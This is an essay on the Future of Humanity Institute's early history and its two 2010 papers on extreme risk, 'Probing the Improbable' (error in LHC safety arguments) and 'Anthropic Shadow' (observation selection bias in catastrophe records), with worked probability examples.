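# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2010: two papers on extreme risks and the turn to AI

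## What the Future of Humanity Institute was by 2010

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including what might destroy humanity, how new technology might change it, and how to think about these questions with so little evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, and was its only director. According to FHI's farewell statement, it closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising starting in 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

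In 2010 the institute's researchers published two papers on why estimates of catastrophic risk may be too low. "Probing the Improbable" deals with the chance that a risk calculation is mistaken. "Anthropic Shadow" deals with disasters that cannot show up in our past because, if they had happened, we would not be here to find them.

Most of the record of FHI's early years comes from people who worked there. The fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns at the outset that his account is not unbiased. The journalist Tom Ough has since written about the institute as an outsider, though largely from interviews with the same people. The dates and sums of money in these histories are more reliable than their judgements of how much FHI mattered.

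### Founding and money

The money came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who had become a writer on the future and then a philanthropist. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty when he learned from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. He took his case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, Bostrom also captivated Martin by talking about existential risk at a donors' dinner, but Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, could find only second-hand versions of the story. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift in its history at the time. A small part of it went to FHI, enough to pay a few people for three years.

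The rest set up what was then the James Martin 21st Century School, a collection of institutes on subjects such as ageing, stem cells, migration and the oceans. FHI belonged both to the School and to the Faculty of Philosophy. The School wanted it to look for long-term issues that the more specialised institutes would miss, and pressed it to say what practical difference its research could make. FHI's offices were in Littlegate House, a block in central Oxford that it shared with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

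FHI's funding was modest. Sandberg puts the Martin School's support at £1.3 million over 2006 to 2012, or around £200,000 a year. Readers commenting on a blog post by Kaj Sotala (2011), *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, found more figures in FHI's annual reports. The budget was £203,665 in the first year and £263,113 in the second. By 2008–09 private donors were giving about £231,000, roughly half the budget, which implies a total near £460,000. One anonymous philanthropist gave £161,308, about a third of the institute's income.

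Carl Shulman, who later wrote papers with Bostrom, estimated in the same discussion that a two-year postdoctoral post cost about $200,000, including office space, travel and benefits. At that price the Martin School's money would have covered roughly three people. Yet FHI seems to have spent only £135,815 of its 2006–07 budget, which is surprising for a group that appeared short of money. The reader who noticed this wondered whether he was misreading the tables. FHI may also have been slow to commit to salaries because it had no guaranteed future income.

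### The people behind the two papers

Sandberg counts himself and two others as salaried researchers in this period, besides the director. He is a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. He and Bostrom had belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to work on the ethics of enhancement. Rafaela Hillerbrand arrived that December to study decisions under risk and uncertainty, and left in October 2008, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

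Hillerbrand wrote "Probing the Improbable" with Sandberg and Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher. Ord was close to FHI from early on and published a paper with Bostrom in 2006, but according to Shulman, his salary came from an Oxford college where he taught. Bostrom and Sandberg wrote "Anthropic Shadow" with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade. Ćirković had been a research associate of FHI since 2008, which was an unpaid position.

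Of the five authors, only Bostrom and Sandberg seem to have been on FHI's payroll by 2010. According to FHI's own achievement report for 2008 to 2010, which Sotala quotes, the research staff had consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of those two years. Roache had been on maternity leave for a year, and the newest fellow, Eric Mandelbaum, chosen from more than 170 applicants, had started two months earlier.

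### From enhancement to catastrophe

FHI's first big project, ENHANCE, examined the ethics and social effects of improving human capacities and had little to do with disasters. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008, and the Oxford team worked on cognitive enhancement, which covers drugs, devices and training that might make people think better. As part of this work, the paper by Bostrom and Ord proposed a "reversal test" for people who object to raising some human trait, such as intelligence. They consider whether they would want the trait lowered instead. If they reject both changes, they need some reason to think the present level is the best one. If they have none, they may simply be attached to the status quo.

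Sandberg admits that the group treated the project partly as cover. It produced the reports that the funder required and used the protected time for questions it cared about more. He writes that three interests gradually took shape from this arrangement: emerging technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic risks, and methods for thinking well about such uncertain matters. These interests may have been more planned than "gradually" implies. According to Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom named much the same three in his speech at the institute's welcome event, with human enhancement first. The change over the next five years was probably in how much weight the institute gave each.

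The technology strand soon went beyond enhancement. In May 2007, FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap the next year. For the methods strand, FHI had helped start a group blog in November 2006, *Overcoming Bias*, about how human judgement goes wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, an unpaid associate, later took it over as his own.

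The institute began studying catastrophes almost at once. In December 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short paper in *Nature* on disasters that would destroy the whole planet, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space into a more stable state. They argued that the Earth's long survival was less reassuring than earlier writers had thought, because observers can only find themselves in places that have survived. They then calculated a new upper limit on the risk that allowed for this.

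The larger effort was a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2008. Bostrom and Ćirković edited the 576-page collection of essays, and the astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword. The essays covered natural catastrophes, nuclear war, biological weapons, terrorism, global warming, advanced nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and social collapse. Specialists had studied most of these separately for years, but treating them as one subject was new.

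A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Existential risks are a narrower and worse category. Following Bostrom, the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* defines them as risks that threaten either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. The second half of the definition covers cases in which nobody has to die. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might qualify.

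From 17 to 20 July 2008 FHI held a conference in Oxford on the same theme. AI was one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on its dangers. Joseph Cirincione, who ran a foundation devoted to nuclear non-proliferation, and the founders of a centre for responsible nanotechnology also took part. In an informal survey, the organisers asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website lists the results as its first research report on the subject. The day after the conference, academics and policymakers met under the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell to discuss how governments, particularly Britain's, could make society more resilient. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Record of the workshop on policy foresight and global catastrophic risks* (2008) ends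 with recommendations to government.

Sandberg calls the conference a milestone in building an academic community around these risks. He helped build that community, so his view calls for some caution, but the conference did reach a wider audience through coverage by *New Scientist*, *The Scotsman* and CNN.

### Writing for academics, and the end of enhancement

The institute had difficulty funding this agenda. Academic funders prefer subjects with a track record and a clear place in a discipline, and the study of human extinction had neither. Sandberg recalls that members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The pressure also affected hiring, because appointment panels included outside faculty members who had to understand a candidate's publications.

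Bostrom gave a similar explanation when readers of the forum LessWrong complained that FHI's work was scattered. Without enough money from private donors, he wrote, the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and do the work that those funds required. He was addressing potential donors and had an obvious interest in saying this, but the incentive is common in universities, and it persisted after FHI's funding improved. In Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, contrasts a philosophy faculty that valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals with an institute that valued ideas for improving the world.

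The pressure did produce papers. FHI reported 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books for November 2005 to July 2007. The achievement report for 2008 to 2010, as summarised in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, highlights 22 journal articles and 3 books, and adds 34 chapters, 95 invited lectures and conference talks, and about 100 media appearances since January 2009. It also names 23 groups or events that Bostrom or Sandberg had advised, including the UK Home Office and the World Economic Forum. The book count slightly overstates the new work, because two of the three were the hardback and paperback of one collection, *Human Enhancement*, and the third was a reissue of a book Bostrom had published in 2002.

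Sotala wanted to know whether FHI or the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that worked on AI risk, would make better use of his donations, so he also looked up citations. By September 2011 the 22 articles had 59 citations in total. A survey of cognitive enhancement accounted for 39, partly because a draft had been online since 2006. "Probing the Improbable" came second with 5. The numbers are tiny, and most of the papers were too new for citations to mean much, but they do show that other academics wanted work on enhancement from FHI at the time. Two of the three events in the achievement report were also about cognitive enhancement.

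FHI was winding down its research on enhancement, its most successful line of work. The European grant had ended in 2008, and Sandberg gives two further reasons. First, the academic debate had settled into a handful of fixed positions, so another paper was unlikely to change anyone's mind. Second, the likely effect of enhancement over the coming years had begun to look minor beside catastrophic risk and AI. Sandberg continued to write on the ethics of neuroscience while the rest of the group moved on. Any scholar might give the first reason for changing subject, but the second follows from FHI's habit of asking where one more paper would do the most good. That habit fit poorly with a funding system that rewards researchers for continuing the work they are known for.

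### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The two papers of 2010 deal with both catastrophic risk and method, and they rely on a few terms from probability theory. The conditional probability of X given A, written P(X|A), is the probability of X supposing A is true.

Suppose a region has 100 old dams, 10 of which have weak foundations. Half of the weak dams and a tenth of the sound ones have cracks. An inspector picks a dam at random. Before she looks at it, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is weak. This is her prior, the probability she gives the hypothesis before considering the new evidence.

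Now she finds a crack. How probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true is the likelihood of that hypothesis: here P(crack|weak) is 0.5 and P(crack|sound) is 0.1. Of the 10 weak dams, 5 have cracks, and so do 9 of the 90 sound ones. That makes 14 cracked dams, 5 of them weak, and so her new probability, the posterior, is 5/14, or about 36%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting:

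P(weak|crack) = P(crack|weak) × P(weak) / P(crack) = (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.14 ≈ 0.36

The 0.14 at the bottom is the overall chance of a crack, averaged over the two possibilities and weighted by their probabilities: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9.

It is easy to confuse P(crack|weak), which is 50%, with P(weak|crack), which is 36%. The two can differ far more when the prior is very small. The crack is informative only because weak dams crack more often than sound ones. If both kinds cracked equally often, the inspector's estimate would stay at 10%.

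Someone estimating the risk that a dam will fail can at least check the figures against other dams. There is only one human species, and it has never gone extinct, so the numbers in an estimate of its extinction risk have to come from theory or from a past that contains no such event.

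## Probing the Improbable: when the argument for safety may be wrong

A risk estimate based on a theory can be wrong because the theory is wrong or because people make mistakes in applying it. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined how the possibility of such errors affects estimates of very small probabilities. They gave the paper as a talk at FHI's 2008 conference, posted a preprint that October and published it in the *Journal of Risk Research* in March 2010. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, launched it in 2008 amid some public worry that it might destroy the Earth.

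Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The estimate can allow for errors in particular parts of the argument, but not for the chance that the whole argument is mistaken, because that would take a further argument, which might be mistaken too.

### The formula

Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is unsound". If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, and it can't have been both, so the two probabilities add up:

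P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, times the chance of the other given the first. This gives the formula at the centre of the paper:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). For their example, Ord and colleagues assume a one in a thousand chance that a solid-looking argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is:

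P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. By Bayes' rule, if the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed. Even if the report called the catastrophe impossible, the probability would still be about one in a million, because setting P(X|A) to zero doesn't change the second term.

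The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are huge. Adding one in a million to a reported risk of 10% barely changes it, and an extra one in a million chance of a house fire would not justify a study.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. For example, it should weaken an argument that disaster is nearly certain. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so they think practically any value of P(X|¬A) will raise it.

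That is usually right, but there are exceptions, such as the lottery example in the forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so Bob's chance of winning stays tiny even if the argument for it fails. The formula raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe only when the catastrophe would be more likely if the argument failed.

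### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually ask whether their model and the numbers they put into it are right. Ord and colleagues thought this left out failures of the background theory and mistakes in the calculations. They divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's mechanics or general relativity. The model covers the asteroid's position, speed and mass, along with choices such as whether to include the pull of other planets. The calculations are the sums done with that model to predict whether the asteroid will hit.

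The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for asteroids and hopeless for electrons in an atom. With T and M for an adequate theory and model, and C for correct calculations:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The chance that a model is adequate depends on the theory behind it, but "Probing the Improbable" treats the arithmetic as independent of both. If the theory, the model given an adequate theory, and the arithmetic each had a 99% chance of being right, the argument would have about a 97% chance of being sound.

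"Probing the Improbable" uses Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as its example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. His model left out the heat produced by radioactive decay, which nobody knew about at the time.

The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. This case is the most worrying one for collider safety, because the scientists were experts in a hard science who knew the stakes were high.

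For calculation, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in several fields. In hospitals, 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. They guessed that risk analysts, who have more time to check, might get one in a thousand simple calculations wrong. Journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. In a statistical model, the estimated retraction rate rose to between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

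These figures don't apply well to physics. "Probing the Improbable" acknowledges that the hard sciences may have fewer errors. It also treats the retraction rate as a lower limit, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But some retractions are for misconduct, and many errors would not turn a safe conclusion into a dangerous one. CERN's safety papers also received far more scrutiny than an ordinary article. The one-in-a-thousand figure is therefore best treated as a placeholder.

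Evidence from the colliders themselves is more relevant but scarce. In 2007 a magnet for the LHC burst during a test. According to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the director of the American laboratory that built it said they had missed "some very simple balance of forces" in four engineering reviews. That was an engineering failure, but the safety arguments had problems too.

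### Three disasters and the cosmic-ray argument

A collider drives particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together, which concentrates energy in a tiny space. People feared three results.

The first was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision tipped a small region into a lower one, the change would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

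Another fear was strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A lump that also contained "strange" quarks, known as a strangelet, might be more stable than ordinary matter. If it had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe the end result as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and stay where it was, doing no harm.

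The last was a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. Ordinary gravity is much too weak for the LHC to make one, but in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes strong enough at very short distances.

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, answered the first fear by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding throughout the history of the universe. If such collisions could trigger vacuum decay, it should have happened long ago. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that they considered head-on collisions between the most energetic cosmic rays, which reach energies far beyond those of any accelerator. In 1984, Hut extended the argument to heavy nuclei, which the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State would later use.

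*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, quantifies this. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place close enough for their effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of vacuum decay at RHIC. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth alone had already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

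The comparison with cosmic rays has a weakness when applied to strangelets and black holes. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it produces keeps moving at very high speed and may break up or leave the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on and can leave their products almost at rest, so these could settle into the planet.

Dar and colleagues closed this gap for strangelets by looking at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into star-forming gas and eventually blow up the stars. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the risk to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of RHIC's operation.

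Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the limit it produced. They also cited Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the cosmic-ray argument, made after RHIC had been running for five years.

The physicist Adrian Kent had already criticized how the RHIC papers described their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) pointed out that their limit on the risk was consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed during such a run. The first version of the RHIC report had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors withdrew this after Kent objected, and declined to say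 what risk would be acceptable.

Kent preferred to count expected deaths. Dar and colleagues put an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years, which for six billion people comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent stressed that this was a ceiling and that the true risk might well be zero. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

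Kent had also anticipated the FHI paper's main point. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that even a one in a million chance of error was "far from negligible" when the possible result was global catastrophe. Ord and colleagues added the formula and a way to break down the error.

### Black holes at the LHC

The argument that colliders posed no danger from black holes changed several times. Johnson writes that in 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC could, under certain assumptions. CERN's 2003 safety report then relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make black holes evaporate but that nobody has observed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

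CERN commissioned new work, and Giddings and Mangano (2008) made a layered case in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They first gave reasons to think that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, then asked what would follow if that were wrong.

Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have made the same kind, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them, as matter stops other charged particles. Yet both have survived for billions of years, so a dangerous black hole would have to last and also lose its charge. But the process that would remove the charge relies on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong, the first layer of the safety argument fails, but the second gets stronger because the black holes would be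 more likely to keep their charge.

The last layer applies even if the black holes are stable and neutral. Their growth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would not threaten the Earth within the planet's remaining lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays should have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, long before they reached their observed ages. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Neutron stars, which are denser still, give a further check.

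Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each layer covers part of the unknown risk left by the one before it. If two independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers aren't fully independent, since the same two people worked them all out and a misunderstanding of how black holes behave could affect more than one. Multiplying would therefore understate the chance that all the layers are flawed. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga thought the danger remained. Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), though Johnson notes that they answered only some of Plaga's arguments.

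### How small the unknowns would have to be

To see whether the remaining risk was acceptable, Ord and colleagues counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive, leaving out future generations. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Then 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) can be no more than 1,000, and P(X) no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. The second term of the formula can't exceed the total, so:

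P(X|¬A)P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the LHC safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Dividing by this caps P(X|¬A) at 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

The limit of 1,000 deaths is generous. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths from such an experiment, and a limit of ten would lower the 0.15% to 0.0015%.

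Oxford's summary of the journal version, *Probing the Improbable* (2010), overstates the paper's result by saying that the LHC's risks "are larger than the official estimates". CERN had published no estimate of those risks, and Ord and colleagues had shown only how small two unknown numbers would need to be.

### Can anyone estimate P(X|¬A)?

Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) criticized the weakest of those numbers, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. One complained that nobody could determine it. Ord and colleagues had conceded nearly as much, writing that we have "very little idea" what value to use. They thought anyone who assumed a low value therefore had to justify it.

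But would the same reasoning forbid dropping a pencil? The paper's answer is that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. A reader called Rob Adams supplied the missing mechanism. He proposed the "pencilet": all matter secretly wants to be pencil, and a pencil that hits the ground fast enough will convert the universe. Give physicists a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong about this, and pencilets a one in ten chance of being real if they are, and the risk is one in 100,000. (Adams put the expected deaths in the millions, but his numbers give 60,000.)

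The problem with the pencilet example is its one-in-ten figure. If an argument against some danger turns out to be flawed, we should go back to what we would have believed without it, and nobody had any reason to believe in pencilets. Physicists did take strange matter seriously as a hypothesis, but a disaster also required several other unlikely things to be true. Another of Schneier's readers made the related point that a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't show that the LHC is dangerous, and that other arguments for its safety may still stand.

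This suggests that P(X|¬A) for the LHC was very low, and quite possibly below 0.15%. The history of the black-hole case also supports this, since CERN's physicists repeatedly replaced their arguments and always found the collider safe. That evidence would be stronger if they had been open to a different answer, but John Ellis, who worked on the 2008 safety report, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

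Ord and colleagues also applied their method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure. This accounts for doubts about whether to use the formula at all, but it doesn't help if the one in a thousand they chose for P(X|¬A) is far too high, because their own estimate of one in a million depends on it.

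The practical advice in "Probing the Improbable" doesn't depend on any of these numbers. The paper recommends having other people repeat the calculations and looking for independent routes to the same answer. It also recommends that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show a danger, and that the two teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates.

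### Replies and later uses

Collider physicists do not seem to have answered the paper in print. In public they mostly avoided probabilities. Johnson describes a 2008 talk at CERN after which a colleague praised Ellis for never using the word "probability". CERN's chief scientist told *The New Yorker* that its officials were to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. Another physicist joked that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had a specific mechanism in mind, not the remote quantum chance that anything might happen.

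The safety claims also grew stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and the safety report based on their work found "no conceivable danger". The committee that reviewed the report then called it "proof", as Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), recounts.

Mangano gave a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at FHI's 2008 conference. Johnson discusses this number alongside the odds of disaster, but his own footnote shows that it is the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. It is therefore a likelihood rather than the probability of a disaster, and it assumes that the astrophysics behind it is right.

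Johnson uses the FHI paper to argue that courts should not rely on calculations that put a risk as tiny. He wants judges to consider who made the safety case, what they stood to gain and how complicated their reasoning was. He also suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the LHC assessment is wrong. Here he relies too much on the figures from other fields, since the one in 10 comes from a study of statistical results in two journals where most of the errors were in rounding and copying.

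Bostrom restated the argument in 2013 and applied it more widely, to new technologies and complex social changes as well as poorly understood natural phenomena. The argument adds less when the estimated risk is already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the complaint that worrying about tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything, and answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny".

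Physicists have since made a similar point about vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues approached 105 experts and got 20 replies. The experts' average estimate of the chance that our vacuum could decay was 45.6%, but six answered 50%, often just to say that they didn't know. In their explanations, 14 of the 20 agreed that the current theory of particles predicts a vacuum that can decay, but added that the theory is probably wrong, or likely to change, at the relevant energies.

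Stone and colleagues say their results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders. They also asked whether any technology, however advanced, could set off the decay. Eleven of the 20 respondents put the chance at zero, and four of those argued, much as Hut and Rees had in 1983, that the decay would have happened already if it were possible.

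## Anthropic Shadow: what our survival hides about past catastrophes

Vacuum decay would have left nobody to observe it, so anyone who looks into the past will find none, whatever the true rate of decay. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because some outcomes leave no observers. The argument that vacuum decay would have happened already if it were possible is subject to this bias, because it relies on our having survived.

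Bostrom's 2002 book, *Anthropic Bias*, opens with the example of a fishing net. A net with six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so the catch is poor evidence of how many small fish live in the pond. The book traces the underlying principle to the physicist Brandon Carter, who stated in 1974 that what we expect to observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. The 2010 FHI paper uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that our existence hides from us in this way.

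### Two earlier papers

Tegmark and Bostrom considered an extreme case in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), in which vacuum decay sterilises an average part of the universe every 10,000 years and we have just been lucky. They thought our survival did not seem to rule out even this.

They looked for evidence that we could have seen whether such disasters were common or rare. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so we would see it destroy another star only at the moment it destroyed us.

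For that case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were frequent, few regions of space would stay intact for that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region is still intact at t if disasters strike once every τ years on average. Fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours if τ were below 2.5 billion years, and fewer than 0.1% if it were below 1.1 billion. They concluded that sterilising events happen at most about once in a billion years. Since the RHIC safety report suggested that nature would trigger such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators below one in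 a trillion a year.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) focused more on life elsewhere. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis argue that complex life must be rare because Earth had just the right amount of catastrophe, enough to clear the way for new kinds of animals but too little to end life. Ćirković replied that any observers would find a past they could have survived, so our own record is a poor guide to what is normal. Other planetary systems are a better guide. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for example, may have ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun has. Ćirković had the idea for the paper during a stay at FHI, and the 2010 paper reused its simple model with the same numbers.

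### One eruption

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) model a stretch of the past that may or may not contain a huge volcanic eruption. They had in mind something like the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which they thought might have come close to ending the human species. P is the chance of the eruption, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. In the model, humanity is certain to survive if there is no eruption.

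There are two ways for us to exist today. Either no eruption happened, with probability 1 − P, or one happened and we survived it, with probability PQ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that our past contains an eruption, given that we exist, is:

P(eruption|we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The paper divides the true chance, P, by this figure and calls the result the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

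If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, eruptions strike 500 and leave survivors on 50 of those. People remain on 550 planets, of which only 50, or about 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. The formula gives the same ratio, 0.55/0.1 = 5.5.

The deadlier the eruption, the larger η becomes. It is infinite at Q = 0, because such an eruption leaves no survivors to find evidence of it. Ćirković and colleagues concluded from this that the historical record should give us no confidence in estimates of how often such events happen. They also described the 5.5 as the factor by which the actual probability exceeds "our initial estimate", and most of the later criticism is about that claim.

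### Craters and cosmic rays

According to "Anthropic Shadow", the bias should affect any hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if its frequency is uncertain and the evidence for it comes mostly from the Earth. The paper lists asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and very strong solar flares. It leaves out collisions with a passing star or black hole, because astronomers can estimate that risk from what they know of our part of the galaxy. Supernovae are a partial case, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies. The Moon keeps a better record of impacts than the Earth does, but nobody could date enough of its craters, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about 4 billion years ago.

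The paper plots the size of known craters on Earth against their age. The part of the chart for large, recent craters is nearly empty, with one clear outlier, the 65-million-year-old Chicxulub crater. Ćirković and colleagues presented this as "a possible illustration" of the shadow, but it is weak evidence because large impacts are rare anyway. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, list an estimate of one impact by an asteroid of at least 5 kilometres every 6 million years, so the last million years would probably lack one even without an anthropic shadow. Ćirković and colleagues also concede in a footnote that telescope searches for asteroids now matter more than craters for estimating the danger.

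Vacuum decay is the paper's main example of an event with Q = 0. Hut and Rees had offered the survival of the Earth and Moon under cosmic rays as reassurance, but the paper says this "should provide us no comfort", because we could not have observed anything else. It finds the same error in CERN's 2008 safety report, which cited the age of the solar system. The paper uses Tegmark and Bostrom's method as its model for avoiding this error.

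### Many eruptions

The paper's second model has N occasions on which a disaster might strike. On each, it strikes with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The chance that observers exist at the end (O) and find k disasters in their past is:

P(k, O|α, β) = C(N,k) α^k (1−α)^(N−k) (1−β)^k

C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N occasions had a disaster. Together with the next two factors, it gives the ordinary chance of k disasters. The last factor is the chance that all k were survivable.

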